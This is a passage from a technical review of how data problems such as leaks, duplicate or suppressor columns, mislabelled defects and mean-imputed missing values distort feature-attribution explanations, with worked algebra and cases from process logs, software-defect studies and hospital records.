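|---|---|---|
| Leak or watermark that the model uses | Credit for the column at fault | Credit spread over everything correlated with it |
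| Exact copy that the model ignores | No credit | As much credit as the column in use |
| Drifting sensor | Credit only if the model uses it | Possible credit even if the model ignores it |
| Deleted column whose information survives in others | No credit | Credit for the deleted column |

The last row describes a result that Chen, Janizek and colleagues observed in health survey data on 25,535 people. Their model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but conditional values still gave it credit, which reduced the credit given to the four features the model did use. A developer who has deleted a leaking column could therefore use conditional values to check whether other columns still carry the leaked information, though a table of correlations can also show this, as Chen and colleagues concede for sensitive features.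 Interventional values are the better guide to a fault that is already affecting predictions, because they give no credit to columns the model does not use.

### Impossible inputs

A drawback of both interventional values and permutation importance is that they make the model predict for combinations of values that never occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), the first version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, gives the example of a model that uses sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

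They show how this can make an irrelevant feature look important. In their simulation, the target is x₁ plus a little noise, x₂ has no effect, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. They train a random forest on 200 examples, nearly all close to the diagonal where x₁ equals x₂. Almost no examples have a high x₁ and a low x₂, so each tree's prediction there is an average of examples from one end of the diagonal or the other, depending on where its splits fall. The forest's prediction in that empty corner therefore varies with x₂, although the target does not. Shuffling x₂ moves many examples into the empty corners, which raises the error.

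In a larger simulation with ten features, random forests and neural networks ranked two correlated features above three others with the same effect, and often above a feature whose effect was 20% larger. Linear models kept the correct order because they continue in a straight line beyond the data.

One alternative is to redraw a feature only from values that are plausible given the other features. Others delete or shuffle the feature and train a new model. These methods have the opposite bias. For a linear model, and a feature with weight w, variance 1 and a correlation of r with one other feature, the formulas in Hooker and Mentch reduce to

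importance by shuffling = 2w²

importance by plausible redraws = 2w²(1 − r²)

At r = 0.9 the second figure is 19% of the first, and it is zero for an exact copy. The choice also matters on real data. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high under ordinary shuffling but low when Hooker and Mentch retrained the model after shuffling.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that errors of this sort affect every non-trivial importance measure that uses unrestricted shuffling. One of their remedies is a conditional version of model reliance. Cynthia Rudin co-wrote both this paper and the one that proposed the original measure.

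An analyst who sees surprisingly high importance for a strongly correlated feature should suspect the explanation method before the data. But impossible inputs do sometimes occur in practice. If a clerk ticks the wrong box and records a man as pregnant, the model's arbitrary response to that combination becomes a real prediction.

### Suppressor variables

A model trained on sound data can also give a large, stable weight to a feature that is unrelated to the target. Suppose a cook measures flour by weighing the full bowl and the empty bowl. The reading for the empty bowl carries no information on its own about how much flour there is, but the correct formula subtracts it. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

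Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, set out the simplest case, which follows a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

y = signal

Suppose x₁ is signal plus noise and x₂ is the same noise alone. A linear model with weights (1, −1) subtracts the noise and predicts y perfectly. The weight on x₂ looks odd because x₂ alone predicts y no better than guessing, but every record is correct. No other linear weights predict y perfectly, so retraining will not remove the odd weight.

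The credit for x₂ can be almost as large as the credit for x₁. If the signal is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the noise has mean 0 and standard deviation s, the interventional SHAP values are x₁ and −x₂, with standard deviations of √(1 + s²) and s. When s is 3, the standard deviation of the credit for x₂ is 95% of that for x₁. Wilming and colleagues note that a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. The ratio of the weights depends partly on the features' units, however, and in their two-feature problem the suppressor's SHAP values always vary less than those of the informative feature.

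*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to adjust the reading, and an explanation then shows age as important. A doctor who knows that age is unrelated to the disease might reject the model or look for an error in the age column.

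Most of the common methods credit suppressors. Wilming and colleagues derive this for permutation importance, for both versions of SHAP, and for LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one example. Additive models have the same weakness, according to Haufe and colleagues. The covariance between each feature and the model's output gives the suppressor no credit. In the simple case the output equals the signal, so the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The problem arises in practice when researchers decode brain recordings, because their models give weight to sources that only cancel noise. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies a covariance correction of this kind before interpreting the weights. A drawback of the correction is that it would credit both columns equally in the example with an unused copy.

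Whether the credit for x₂ is a mistake depends on what the reader wants to know. Haufe and colleagues hold that an important feature should be statistically associated with the target, and that without this guarantee attributions cannot reliably diagnose data or models. High credit for sex in a hiring model, for instance, might mean that the model is removing the influence of sex from another feature. They also point out that a real change in x₂, such as a heavier bowl, leaves the output unchanged because it raises both readings. But if the cook writes down 50 grams too little for the empty bowl, the answer is 50 grams too high. The credit for x₂ correctly shows that a recording error there would change the answer, but it is not evidence that an error has occurred.

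It is unclear how often this matters. Haufe and colleagues write that suppressors are widespread in real data, but *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says their effect on explanations in practice is hard to estimate and likely differs between fields.

### Limits on inferring a model's behavior

An analyst may ask a narrower question, such as whether a prediction would change if one reading were slightly different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that an analyst cannot, in general, answer it from some of the most popular attributions. Their theorems cover methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline set of examples. It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of one function per feature,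 each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from a baseline input to the example.

A model with one feature shows the difficulty. Completeness then leaves only one possible attribution:

attribution = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

The slope of f at x does not appear in this formula. Take one model that is flat around x and another that is steep there, with the same output at x itself. Adjusting the models far away from x can give them the same average, and then they have the same attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the construction to many features. For any two patterns of behavior near an example, they find two models that show those patterns and give the feature the same attribution. It follows that any rule for reading the attribution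 satisfies

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Here specificity is the worst-case chance of correctly identifying a model that ignores small changes in the feature, and sensitivity is the worst-case chance of correctly identifying one that responds to them. A coin toss does just as well, with 0.5 for each.

The theorem applies only to flexible classes of models, such as neural networks of moderate size, and not to linear models. It also assumes that the feature can take more than a few values, so it does not cover yes-or-no columns. Since it is a worst-case result, ordinary training might rarely produce the troublesome models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They shifted features by up to a tenth of their range and checked whether the size of the attributions identified the features to which the output was most sensitive.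 SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Simple slopes and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

They recommend changing the input and running the model again, many times if necessary. For a watermark of ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would catch over 90% of the models whose output changes by more than 1% when the pixels change by 5%. The procedure gives no false alarms, but the calculation assumes a known limit on how sharply the model's output can change with its input.

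The theorem in this work concerns what a user can learn from an attribution method that is complete and linear. Caraker and colleagues misread it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP has both. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) derives a related limit from simpler assumptions. It shows that attributions to single features cannot represent some very simple functions that contain one group of correlated features, and it proposes attributions to groups instead.

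A suspicious column may still be a problem even if its attribution is near zero. The theorem concerns small changes around a single example, so it is less relevant to a leak that dominates a model across the whole dataset.

### Checks that separate the causes

Bertossi and Geerts (2020), in *Data Quality and Explainable AI*, propose using explanations to define dirty data. They treat dirtiness as relative to the task, and suggest that explanations could help to measure it and to find repairs. For example, a table that gives temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit might be clean for forecasting sales but dirty for learning what drives them. The proposal is a sketch, and suppressors are one difficulty in completing it. If the definition treated data as dirty whenever an explanation gave credit to an unrelated feature, it would wrongly label the cook's correct reading of the empty bowl as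 dirty.

Without an agreed definition, an analyst has to test the four causes against one another. The table gives the usual results.

| Cause | Raw values | Other seeds and samples | Second explanation method | Repair or removal of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data problem | Often repeats, spikes, impossible values or wrong timing | Oddity usually stays | Oddity usually stays | Oddity disappears after a repair |
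| True but surprising relation | Nothing wrong | Oddity stays | Oddity stays | Accuracy falls after removal, unless other features carry the same information |
| Explanation method | Nothing wrong | Oddity often stays | Oddity changes or disappears | Accuracy falls for a suppressor and barely changes for an irrelevant feature |
| Chance in training | Nothing wrong | Oddity comes and goes | Oddity may stay | Accuracy barely changes, and credit moves to a substitute |

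The analyst should start with the raw values of the suspect feature: its most common values, the code for a missing entry, and when someone recorded it. The time matters because a column can leak the outcome even when every value in it is accurate. Keeping an untouched copy of the data also helps. Burkart and Huber point out that a hospital needs its uncleaned records to learn from data-entry mistakes and prevent new ones.

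Retraining with other seeds and other samples of the rows tests whether an odd explanation is due to chance. If the oddity appears in only some of the retrained models, the analyst should not read much into one model's ranking. The data may still have a problem, though, because duplicate columns cause the same instability. Conditional Shapley values are no substitute for retraining. Caraker and colleagues prove that the same impossibility result applies to these values when the competing features have equal causal effects.

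The second explanation method should have different weaknesses from the first. Permutation importance and interventional SHAP both run the model on impossible inputs, so agreement between them is weak evidence. A method that redraws the feature from values that are plausible given the other features is a better comparison. The analyst can also check whether the feature is associated with the target on its own. If it isn't, but the model's accuracy still depends on it, the feature may be a suppressor or may matter only in combination with another feature.

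Finally, the analyst repairs or removes the feature, retrains the model with the same settings and split, and compares accuracy and explanations before and after. If held-out accuracy falls after removal, the analyst still cannot tell whether the feature was a suppressor, a leak or a true predictor, because deleting any of these lowers it. In the suppressor example with s = 1, deleting x₂ raises the squared error of the best linear model from zero to half the variance of y.

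Repairing the data is more informative where possible. If the analyst replaces false values with correct ones from the original records and the odd explanation disappears while held-out accuracy holds steady, the false values probably caused it. If accuracy also falls, the model was probably relying on them. A leak has no correct values to restore, so the analyst must remove it and test the models trained with and without it on data that contain only what would be known at the time of prediction.

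## Experiments that compare accuracy and explanations across differently prepared data

To test whether a data problem makes explanations worse without lowering accuracy, a researcher can prepare one dataset in two ways, train the same type of model on each version, and compare both accuracy and explanations. Some of the experiments closest to this design measured only the explanations. When researchers also measured accuracy, it usually changed a little and sometimes a lot.

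### Business-process logs

A process log records each case as a sequence of events, such as the steps a bank takes to handle a loan application. In the preprint of their study, Elkhawaga and colleagues used four public logs, which cover sepsis patients, Italian traffic fines, loan applications at a Dutch financial institution, and hospital billing. They defined the outcome in different ways to create nine yes-or-no prediction tasks from these logs. The logs contain between 776 and 129,615 cases, and the share of positive cases ranges from under 1% to 47%.

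A running case can have any number of events, but the models in the study take a fixed-length list of numbers. *Aggregation* encoding summarizes all events so far, for example by counting each activity and taking the minimum and mean of each amount. One model can handle cases of every length this way. *Index* encoding gives each event position its own columns and requires a separate model for each case length. The researchers trained logistic regression and XGBoost on the encoded data. They took each model's built-in importance scores, computed permutation importance and SHAP values, and ran the whole procedure twice.

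Encoding caused many of the data problems. In the loan log, the column for an event's origin always contained the value "other", yet after aggregation it had 20 different values. Aggregation probably counted how often "other" had occurred, which equals the number of events so far, and the researchers had cut these cases off at 20 events. A useless column had thus become a copy of the event number. Aggregation also produced new constant columns, such as the lowest event number in each case. Index encoding gives each category its own column, so some encoded columns were 99% zeros. Correlations carried over or grew stronger. Monthly cost, number of terms, requested amount and offered amount were strongly correlated in the loan log and remained so under both encodings.

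The number of columns could become very large. According to the journal version by Elkhawaga and colleagues, the task of predicting refused loans had 722 columns under aggregation. Under index encoding, it had 120 after one event and 7,214 after sixteen. One of the sepsis tasks had 543 columns for 226 training cases. With more columns than cases, a linear model can usually fit the training data in infinitely many ways, even if no two columns are identical.

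The two runs agreed for some explanations and not for others:

| Explanation | Aggregation encoding | Index encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression weights | Same features and weights | Similar features for longer cases, different weights |
| XGBoost's built-in importance | Different features, with partial agreement on sepsis | Same features and scores, except for refused loans |
| Permutation importance | Same features and scores | Same, except for refused loans |
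| SHAP for logistic regression | Same order | Same order |
| SHAP for XGBoost | Same first feature, different order below it, except on sepsis | Same first feature, different order below it, except on sepsis |

Two runs can reveal severe instability but cannot measure how common it is. If two features swap places in 10% of pairs of retrained models, a single pair will still rank them in the same order 90% of the time. Some of the agreement is also uninformative, because logistic regression with a ridge penalty has only one best set of weights, which a solver that runs to completion will find every time. The researchers stopped at two runs because of the computation required. In a companion paper on largely the same logs, *XAI in the Context of Predictive Process Monitoring* (2022), the same group again found permutation importance more stable over two runs, while the stability of SHAP depended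 on the model.

Elkhawaga and colleagues also compared the explanations with each feature's mutual information with the outcome, which measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the outcome. In the aggregated data, the features with the largest logistic regression weights did not overlap with those with the highest mutual information, except in the traffic fines data. There the top two features matched, but both summarized the time since the last event and were highly correlated. XGBoost's most important features also differed from those with the highest mutual information, with the index-encoded data on refused loans as the main exception. They conclude that collinearity and the number of columns usually lead both types of model to rely less on features that the outcome depends on.

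Sound data would produce some of this disagreement too. The second of two identical columns has as much mutual information with the outcome as the first, but a model that already uses the first has no need for it. Raw weights are also a poor basis for comparison when columns are mostly zeros. For a column that equals 1 in a fraction p of the rows and 0 elsewhere, with weight w in a linear model,

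mean absolute SHAP value = 2p(1 − p)|w|

A column that is 99% zeros therefore needs a weight about 25 times that of an evenly split column to have the same SHAP importance. Rankings by weight and by SHAP value can differ completely, even though both describe the model correctly.

At least one of the dependence estimates is wrong. In the aggregated loan data, the lowest event number in a case was among the five features with the highest mutual information, although it was constant, and a constant column has no mutual information with anything. The measurements also suggest a leak that the preprint does not discuss. In two of the sepsis tasks, the outcome depended fairly strongly, with a coefficient of nearly 0.4, on the time remaining in the case, which is not known until the case is over.

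The preprint relies on an earlier benchmark for accuracy and gives no accuracy figures of its own. A peer reviewer of the version submitted to *Applied Sciences* objected that Elkhawaga and colleagues had not evaluated the trained models with error metrics. Another reviewer wrote that readers might think the listed observations were cherry-picked and asked for statistical tests, but accepted the revised paper.

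The published version does measure accuracy. It covers three of the logs and five tasks, which the two encodings turn into 18 prepared datasets, and Elkhawaga and colleagues report these AUC values:

| Task | XGBoost, aggregation | XGBoost, index | Logistic regression, aggregation | Logistic regression, index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis: return to the emergency room | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
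| Sepsis: admission to intensive care | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Traffic fines | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Loan accepted | 0.86 | – | 0.82 | – |
| Loan refused | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

*(Index figures are averages over models for different case lengths.)*

Accuracy therefore changed with the encoding, by about 0.05 to 0.42. Index encoding was better for refused loans but worse for fines. The first row deserves little weight because the paper reports that only 0.26% of cases in that task were positive. That would be two of 776 patients, so one or two people would have determined the AUC.

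None of these figures compares data with a given problem to data without it. A direct test would delete the hour column, keep the time since midnight, and retrain. The algebra of redundant features suggests that accuracy would hardly change, but the AUC table cannot confirm this. It is plausible that problems in these logs may harm explanations without lowering accuracy, but the experiments provide much stronger evidence that explanations suffer than that accuracy holds steady.

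### Correlated software metrics

Research on software defects has tested both accuracy and explanations on the same data. A defect model predicts which files or modules of a program contain bugs from metrics such as length, complexity and the number of recent changes. Researchers also interpret these models to learn what causes bugs. If complexity appears to be a cause, a project manager might tell programmers to write simpler code. But longer files tend to be more complex, so the metrics are often strongly correlated.

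Jiarpakdee, Tantithamthavorn and Hassan, in *The Impact of Correlated Metrics on the Interpretation of Defect Models*, studied how correlation between metrics affects nine ways of ranking them. One of these, ANOVA Type I, is the default in a widely used function of the statistics language R. It credits the first metric in the model's formula with everything that metric can explain, and the next metric only with what is left. Type II instead credits each metric only with what it adds to all the others.

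A linear example shows the effect. Suppose that size alone determines the number of bugs and that complexity has a correlation of r with size:

| Method | Credit for size | Credit for complexity | Credits at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I, size first | 1 | 0 | 100% and 0% |
| Type I, complexity first | 1 − r² | r² | 19% and 81% |
| Type II, any order | 1 − r² | 0 | 19% and 0% |

A researcher who wants to show that complexity causes bugs could get that result by listing complexity first in the model. All three rows describe the same fitted model, so the change in credit does not affect accuracy. Type II puts the metrics in the right order here but gives size far too little credit.

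The experiment used 14 datasets from Apache and Eclipse projects and from proprietary software, with 340 to 18,471 modules each. For each dataset, the researchers removed metrics until no two had a rank correlation above 0.7 and no metric was easy to predict from the others (the cutoff was a variance inflation factor of 5, at which the other metrics explain 80% of a metric's variance). They trained logistic regressions and random forests on 100 random resamples of the data, and tested each model on the rows left out of its resample.

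To measure how correlated metrics affect rankings, the researchers took the top-ranked metric in the cleaned data, put back one metric that was correlated with it, and checked whether the top-ranked metric was still first.

| Ranking method | Datasets where the top metric stayed first | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| ANOVA Type I | 0% | To 7th place |
| ANOVA Type II, four versions | 55% to 84% | To 9th place |
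| Gini importance in random forests | 88% | To 2nd place |
| Permutation importance in random forests, two versions | 55% and 92% | To 4th place |

Gini importance measures how cleanly a feature's splits separate defective modules from sound ones. Random forests were more robust than regression, which Jiarpakdee and colleagues attribute partly to some trees being built without the correlated metric. Adding one column could also change the importance ranking of metrics that were not strongly correlated with it. Under Type I ANOVA, the rank correlation between the old and new orders of these metrics was as low as −0.1, while in the forests it was always at least 0.9.

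They then compared the original data with the fully cleaned data. Before cleaning, a regression-based method and a method based on random forests ranked the same metric first in at most 43% of the datasets. Cleaning raised the agreement between pairs of methods by 15 to 64 percentage points. Accuracy changed only slightly, with differences in AUC and two other scores centered on zero and below 5 percentage points. An earlier version, *The Impact of Correlated Metrics on Defect Models* (2018), used 15 datasets and called the effect on performance negligible. The later version is more cautious and advises care when removing metrics from models of safety-critical software.

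This is better evidence for the original claim than the process logs, because the same change to the data had a small effect on the scores and a large effect on the rankings. It does not show that the rankings became correct. If two methods agree that size matters most after an analyst has removed complexity, their agreement partly reflects the analyst's choice of which metric to keep. After the researchers removed metrics, Type I still gave a different top metric in 71% of the datasets when they reordered the formula. With a stricter correlation limit of 0.5, the figure was 43%.

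In 83 of 101 public datasets, the researchers found correlated metrics among those most strongly related to defects. Two popular methods for selecting features automatically still chose metrics that had correlations of up to 0.98 with each other.

### Mislabelled defects

Wrong labels affected both accuracy and explanations in a study of two open-source projects, Jackrabbit and Lucene. Defect datasets usually take their labels from issue reports, in which users and programmers report bugs and request features. An earlier team had read the two projects' reports by hand and corrected their categories. Of the reports filed as defects, 24% in Jackrabbit and 29% in Lucene were not defects. Only 1% to 2% of the other reports were actually defects.

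In *The Impact of Mislabelling on the Performance and Interpretation of Defect Prediction Models*, Tantithamthavorn, McIntosh and colleagues (2015) used 3,931 reports to measure the effects of mislabelling over 22 software releases. They trained three random forests on each resample of the data: one with the corrected labels, one with the real mistakes, and one with the same number of randomly placed mistakes. They repeated this 1,000 times and tested all the models against the corrected labels.

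Precision, the share of flagged files that are truly defective, was typically the same with and without the real labelling mistakes. But the mistakes reduced recall, the share of defective files that the model finds, to a median of 68% of its former value in Jackrabbit and 56% in Lucene. A developer with only the mislabelled data could easily miss this drop, because the test labels would contain the same kind of mistakes.

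The real labelling mistakes affected the top-ranked metrics in the explanations less than they affected recall. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues grouped metrics into ranks whose average importance differed significantly. Of the metrics in the first rank with correct labels, 85% in Jackrabbit and 80% in Lucene stayed there when the labels contained the real mistakes, and the rest fell by one rank. Lower ranks were less stable, with 31% of second-rank metrics in Jackrabbit and 75% in Lucene moving to another rank. The researchers had already removed metrics that could be almost fully predicted from the others, so exact or near-exact copies are unlikely to have caused these changes.

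Wrong reports do limited damage even when there are many of them, partly because a file counts as defective if even one report correctly links it to a defect. If each report had an independent 24% chance of being wrong, a file with three reports would have all three wrong only 1.4% of the time. Real mistakes are not independent, though, and the best predictor of a mislabelled report was its author's record of mislabelling earlier ones. Randomly placed mistakes harmed recall and the rankings more than real ones did, so an experiment that uses random label errors can overstate how much real errors would change an explanation.

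### Missing values

The method used to fill gaps can decide which feature gets the credit while barely changing the score. Suppose the target is y = wx + noise, with w positive, and a second feature z has no effect of its own but has a correlation of r with x. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and a random fraction m of the x values is missing. If the analyst fills each gap with the mean, the best linear model has these weights:

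weight of x = w(1 − r²) / [1 − (1 − m)r²]

weight of z = wrm / [1 − (1 − m)r²]

The model gives weight to z because z carries information about x in the rows where x is missing. If the analyst instead fills each gap with rz, the best guess of x from z, the filled column already contains that information, so the best weights are w for the filled column and 0 for z.

With a correlation of 0.9, 20% of the values missing, and normally distributed features that explain 20% of the target's variance when complete, the two methods give these results:

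| | Gaps filled with the mean | Gaps filled from z |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of x | 0.54w | w |
| Weight of z | 0.51w | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value of x | 0.34w | 0.78w |
| Mean absolute SHAP value of z | 0.41w | 0 |
| Share of variance explained | 17.8% | 19.2% |

The SHAP values in the table are interventional. When missing values are filled with the mean, z has a larger SHAP value than x, and with the other method z has a SHAP value of zero. Each explanation is correct for its own model. The models' scores differ by 1.4 percentage points, which is easy to overlook in a small test set, and a developer who noticed the difference would learn only that one model predicts slightly better.

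The effect grows with the share of missing values. Dapaah and Grabowski's *When Data Quality Issues Collide* shows a common way of limiting it. The paper discards columns with more than 40% missing values, because heavy imputation can distort the structure of a dataset, and fills the remaining gaps in numeric columns with the median. In the example above, where the median equals the mean, a column that is 40% empty would have a weight of 0.37w, against 0.70w for z. A cutoff that is reasonable for studying performance, as the paper does, can still be too high for finding out which feature matters.

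Gaps in real data are seldom random. A laboratory test may be missing because a doctor saw no need for it, and a model can then use the filled-in value as a sign that the test was not done. Missing data may also make explanations less repeatable. Caraker and colleagues conclude in *The Attribution Impossibility* that it compounds the instability that correlated features cause.

### How common unstable attributions are

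An explanation can also change when the data is prepared the same way and only the training seed differs. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found that 68% had at least one pair of correlated features with a flip rate above 10%.

This criterion is easy to meet, because one such pair is enough even in a dataset with hundreds of pairs. According to the paper's introduction, the most important feature changes in 68% of the datasets, which is a much stronger claim. The introduction also describes a credit model in which income and the ratio of debt to income each rank first about half the time. But the three correlated pairs in the researchers' own Lending Club data were stable.

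They estimate that the survey has a statistical power of 32% at the 10% threshold. Power is the chance of detecting a real effect, so the survey would miss about two in three borderline cases. This is why they call 68% a conservative lower bound. However, chance can also push a stable pair over the threshold. If a dataset has 30 correlated pairs and each has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 45%. The 68% figure is a lower bound only if misses outnumber false alarms.

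The criterion also does not include accuracy, so 68% is not the share of datasets on which equally accurate models disagree. The earlier algebra gives good reason to expect similar scores when features are nearly identical, but an analyst would have to compare the retrained models' scores when correlations are weaker.

Class imbalance makes the instability worse, according to Caraker and colleagues. Logistic regression offers a simple explanation. With n cases, a share p of positive ones, and two standardized features that have weak effects and a correlation of r,

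variance of each weight ≈ 1 / [n p(1 − p)(1 − r²)]

If 5% of the cases are positive, as in one of the hospital billing tasks, the variance is 5.3 times what it would be with equal classes. A correlation of 0.9 also multiplies it by 5.3, and the two together multiply it by about 28. Unlike collinearity, imbalance also makes the predictions worse, because it makes the sum of the two weights uncertain as well as their difference.

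*When Data Quality Issues Collide* reports that, across 374 software defect datasets, most types of model began to lose performance once imbalance passed 0.65 to 0.70 on the paper's scale. The threshold for irrelevant features was higher, at 0.94. Dapaah and Grabowski did not examine explanations of these models, but their results suggest that accuracy reveals imbalance earlier than it reveals irrelevant features. They also found that problems rarely occur alone. Even errors in feature values, the least frequent of the five problems they measured, appeared with another problem in more than 93% of the datasets. An analyst who finds an unstable ranking in real data will therefore often have several possible causes to test.

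## Cases from hospital records

The best-documented cases of an odd explanation leading someone to a data problem come from hospital records. Most of the models are additive, so a doctor can read each shape function as a risk curve and look for places where it contradicts medical knowledge. The curves show risk as log-odds, so a value of 0.22 multiplies the odds of death by 1.25, and a value of 1 multiplies them by 2.7.

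### Heart rates coded as zero

Chen and colleagues trained an Explainable Boosting Machine to predict death from pneumonia. Its curve for heart rate was high at 10 to 30 beats a minute and at 125 to 200, as doctors would expect. Between 38 and 125, the range of most healthy adults, the curve was flat and added 0.22 to the risk score. Its lowest value, −0.04, was at a heart rate of zero.

The raw values explain both oddities. The dataset contained a zero in place of a missing heart rate for 91% of patients, and no patient had a value between 38 and 125. Staff had apparently recorded heart rates only when they were abnormal. Most patients with a zero therefore had normal heart rates, and the model's low risk predictions for them were correct. The model had no examples between 38 and 125, so it interpolated between the high risks for slow and fast heart rates.

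For a patient who is average in every other respect, moving from −0.04 to 0.22 raises the predicted chance of death from about 10.5% to 13.2%. A held-out test cannot detect this error, because none of the test patients has a heart rate in the empty range. The model would also remain accurate in use as long as staff left out normal values. If a hospital installed monitors that recorded every heart rate, the model would start to overestimate the risk of people with normal readings. The prediction was meant for deciding which patients to admit, so some people with normal readings might be admitted when they would be safer at home.

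Chen and colleagues expect boosted trees, random forests and neural networks to make much the same error, since most models interpolate between the regions where they have data. A Bayesian model with a strong prior assumption of average risk might avoid it. They say previous users of the data had not noticed the problem, but a member of their own group had already co-written a paper reporting it. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues plotted a similar curve from the same data, noticed its unusual shape, and found the zeros and the empty range. They left open what risk a model should assign where it has no data.

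### Oxygen ratios filled with the mean

The second case comes from MIMIC-II, a public database of intensive-care patients. One feature was the P/F ratio, which is the oxygen pressure in a patient's blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. A low ratio indicates poor lung function. The risk curve fell as the ratio rose, as expected, except for a sudden, deep dip at about 323.

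Doctors can check blood oxygen roughly by pinching a fingertip and watching how fast the color returns. If it returns quickly, they often don't measure the P/F ratio, so 60% of the patients had no recorded ratio, and most of them probably had healthy lungs. Someone had filled in the missing values with the mean of the other 40%, which was 323.6. The model learned, correctly, that patients with exactly this value had a low risk.

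The error affects patients whose measured ratio really is about 323. Suppose they make up 1% of all patients and 20% of them die, compared with 5% of the patients with no measurement. The model cannot separate the two groups by this feature, so it sees a single group with a death rate of

(60 × 5% + 1 × 20%) / 61 = 5.2%

The model's prediction is almost perfect for the 60% and about a quarter of what it should be for the 1%. Average accuracy barely changes, but the future patients whose risk it underestimates have impaired lungs and might get too little care.

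The high end of the curve suggests another fault, which Chen and colleagues do not discuss. They describe patients with ratios of around 1,000 and above as healthy, but the ratio cannot go much above 760. The oxygen pressure in blood cannot exceed that in the inhaled air, which is the oxygen fraction times the total air pressure (about 760 mmHg at sea level, and slightly more on a ventilator). Ratios of 1,000 probably come from pairing a blood sample with an oxygen setting from a different time. Patients with these ratios may still have been recovering, so their low risk could be real, but the ratios are a poor guide to what the missing ones would have been.

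### An automatic search for spikes

Chen and colleagues wrote a program to find such dips and spikes. Filling gaps with a feature's mean leaves the mean unchanged, and the same is true of the median, so the program can compute either value from the filled data and check only the part of the curve that contains it.

The curve of an Explainable Boosting Machine consists of many short flat steps, or bins. For each bin, the program computes a second difference, which measures how sharply the curve bends there. With bins of equal width it is proportional to

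value on the left − 2 × value in the bin + value on the right

If three neighboring bins have values of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, the second difference is 0. If the middle value is −0.50 instead, it is 1.5. A standard outlier-detection method then compares the second differences of all bins in all the curves, with a threshold that marks about 5% of them as outliers. The program flags a feature if the bin containing its mean is an outlier.

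When missing values in MIMIC-II were filled with each feature's mean, the program flagged 4 of the 13 continuous features. One was heart rate, whose spike was so small that the researchers had not noticed it by eye. Chance is unlikely to explain this. If each mean had an independent 5% chance of falling in a marked bin, four or more would do so only about 0.3% of the time.

A flag means that the curve bends sharply at the mean, not that the feature harms patients. Chen and colleagues call the flagged features potentially harmful but did not check the predictions for real patients near the mean. Their method, as described, also depends on units. Expressing a length in centimeters instead of millimeters makes its second differences 100 times as large, so the choice of unit alone can make a feature an outlier unless the analyst first puts all features on a common scale.

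### Why the values were missing

In both cases, the problem arose because doctors had decided which patients to measure. If values are missing *completely at random*, every patient is equally likely to have a missing value, and the patients with missing values have average risk. Chen and colleagues based a test on this. The analyst gives missing values a code that no real value can have, such as −5 for a blood test, and trains the model. Each curve is centered to average zero, so the step at −5 should be close to zero if the values are missing completely at random. The test divides the height of the step by its standard error and rejects randomness if the result is too far from zero.

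They compared it with Little's test, a standard statistical check from 1988, by deleting ages from a complete version of MIMIC-II. For each share of ages deleted, they made 200 datasets with deletions at random and 200 in which the deletions depended on the patient's other features. They set both tests to raise a false alarm 5% of the time.

| Share of ages deleted | False alarms, Little's test | False alarms, curve test | Patterns detected, Little's test | Patterns detected, curve test |
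|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% | 8.0% | 100% | 91.0% |
| 20% | 7.0% | 0.5% | 100% | 88.5% |
| 30% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 100% | 89.0% |

Chen and colleagues emphasize their test's low false-alarm rate when many values are missing, but Little's test looks better overall, since its false-alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5% and it missed nothing. The advantage of the curve test is that its plot shows which way the patients with gaps differ. A step near zero is weak evidence that the gaps are random, because they may depend on something unrelated to the risk of death.

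In US birth records from 2013, the father's education is missing for two different reasons. Some fathers declined to state it, and a model of infant deaths gave their infants a slightly raised risk. Another 10% of records came from areas that still used a 1989 birth certificate without the question, and for these the risk was slightly below average. The test showed that these gaps were not random, even though the certificate had nothing to do with any father's education, probably because the areas with the old form had different populations. A single code for both groups would have hidden the difference in risk.

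An analyst can also train a model to predict which values are missing. In MIMIC-II, a model predicted missing sodium values from the other features with an AUC of 0.99. The most important feature was bilirubin, a measure of liver function. The model's curve for bilirubin was flat wherever bilirubin had been measured and much higher where it was missing. This is because the comprehensive blood panel includes both tests and the basic panel includes only sodium, so a patient with a bilirubin result always has a sodium result. The reverse is not true, and missing bilirubin values were harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.73. Another curve showed that doctors were less likely to measure urea in patients with a normal temperature.

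### More advanced imputation

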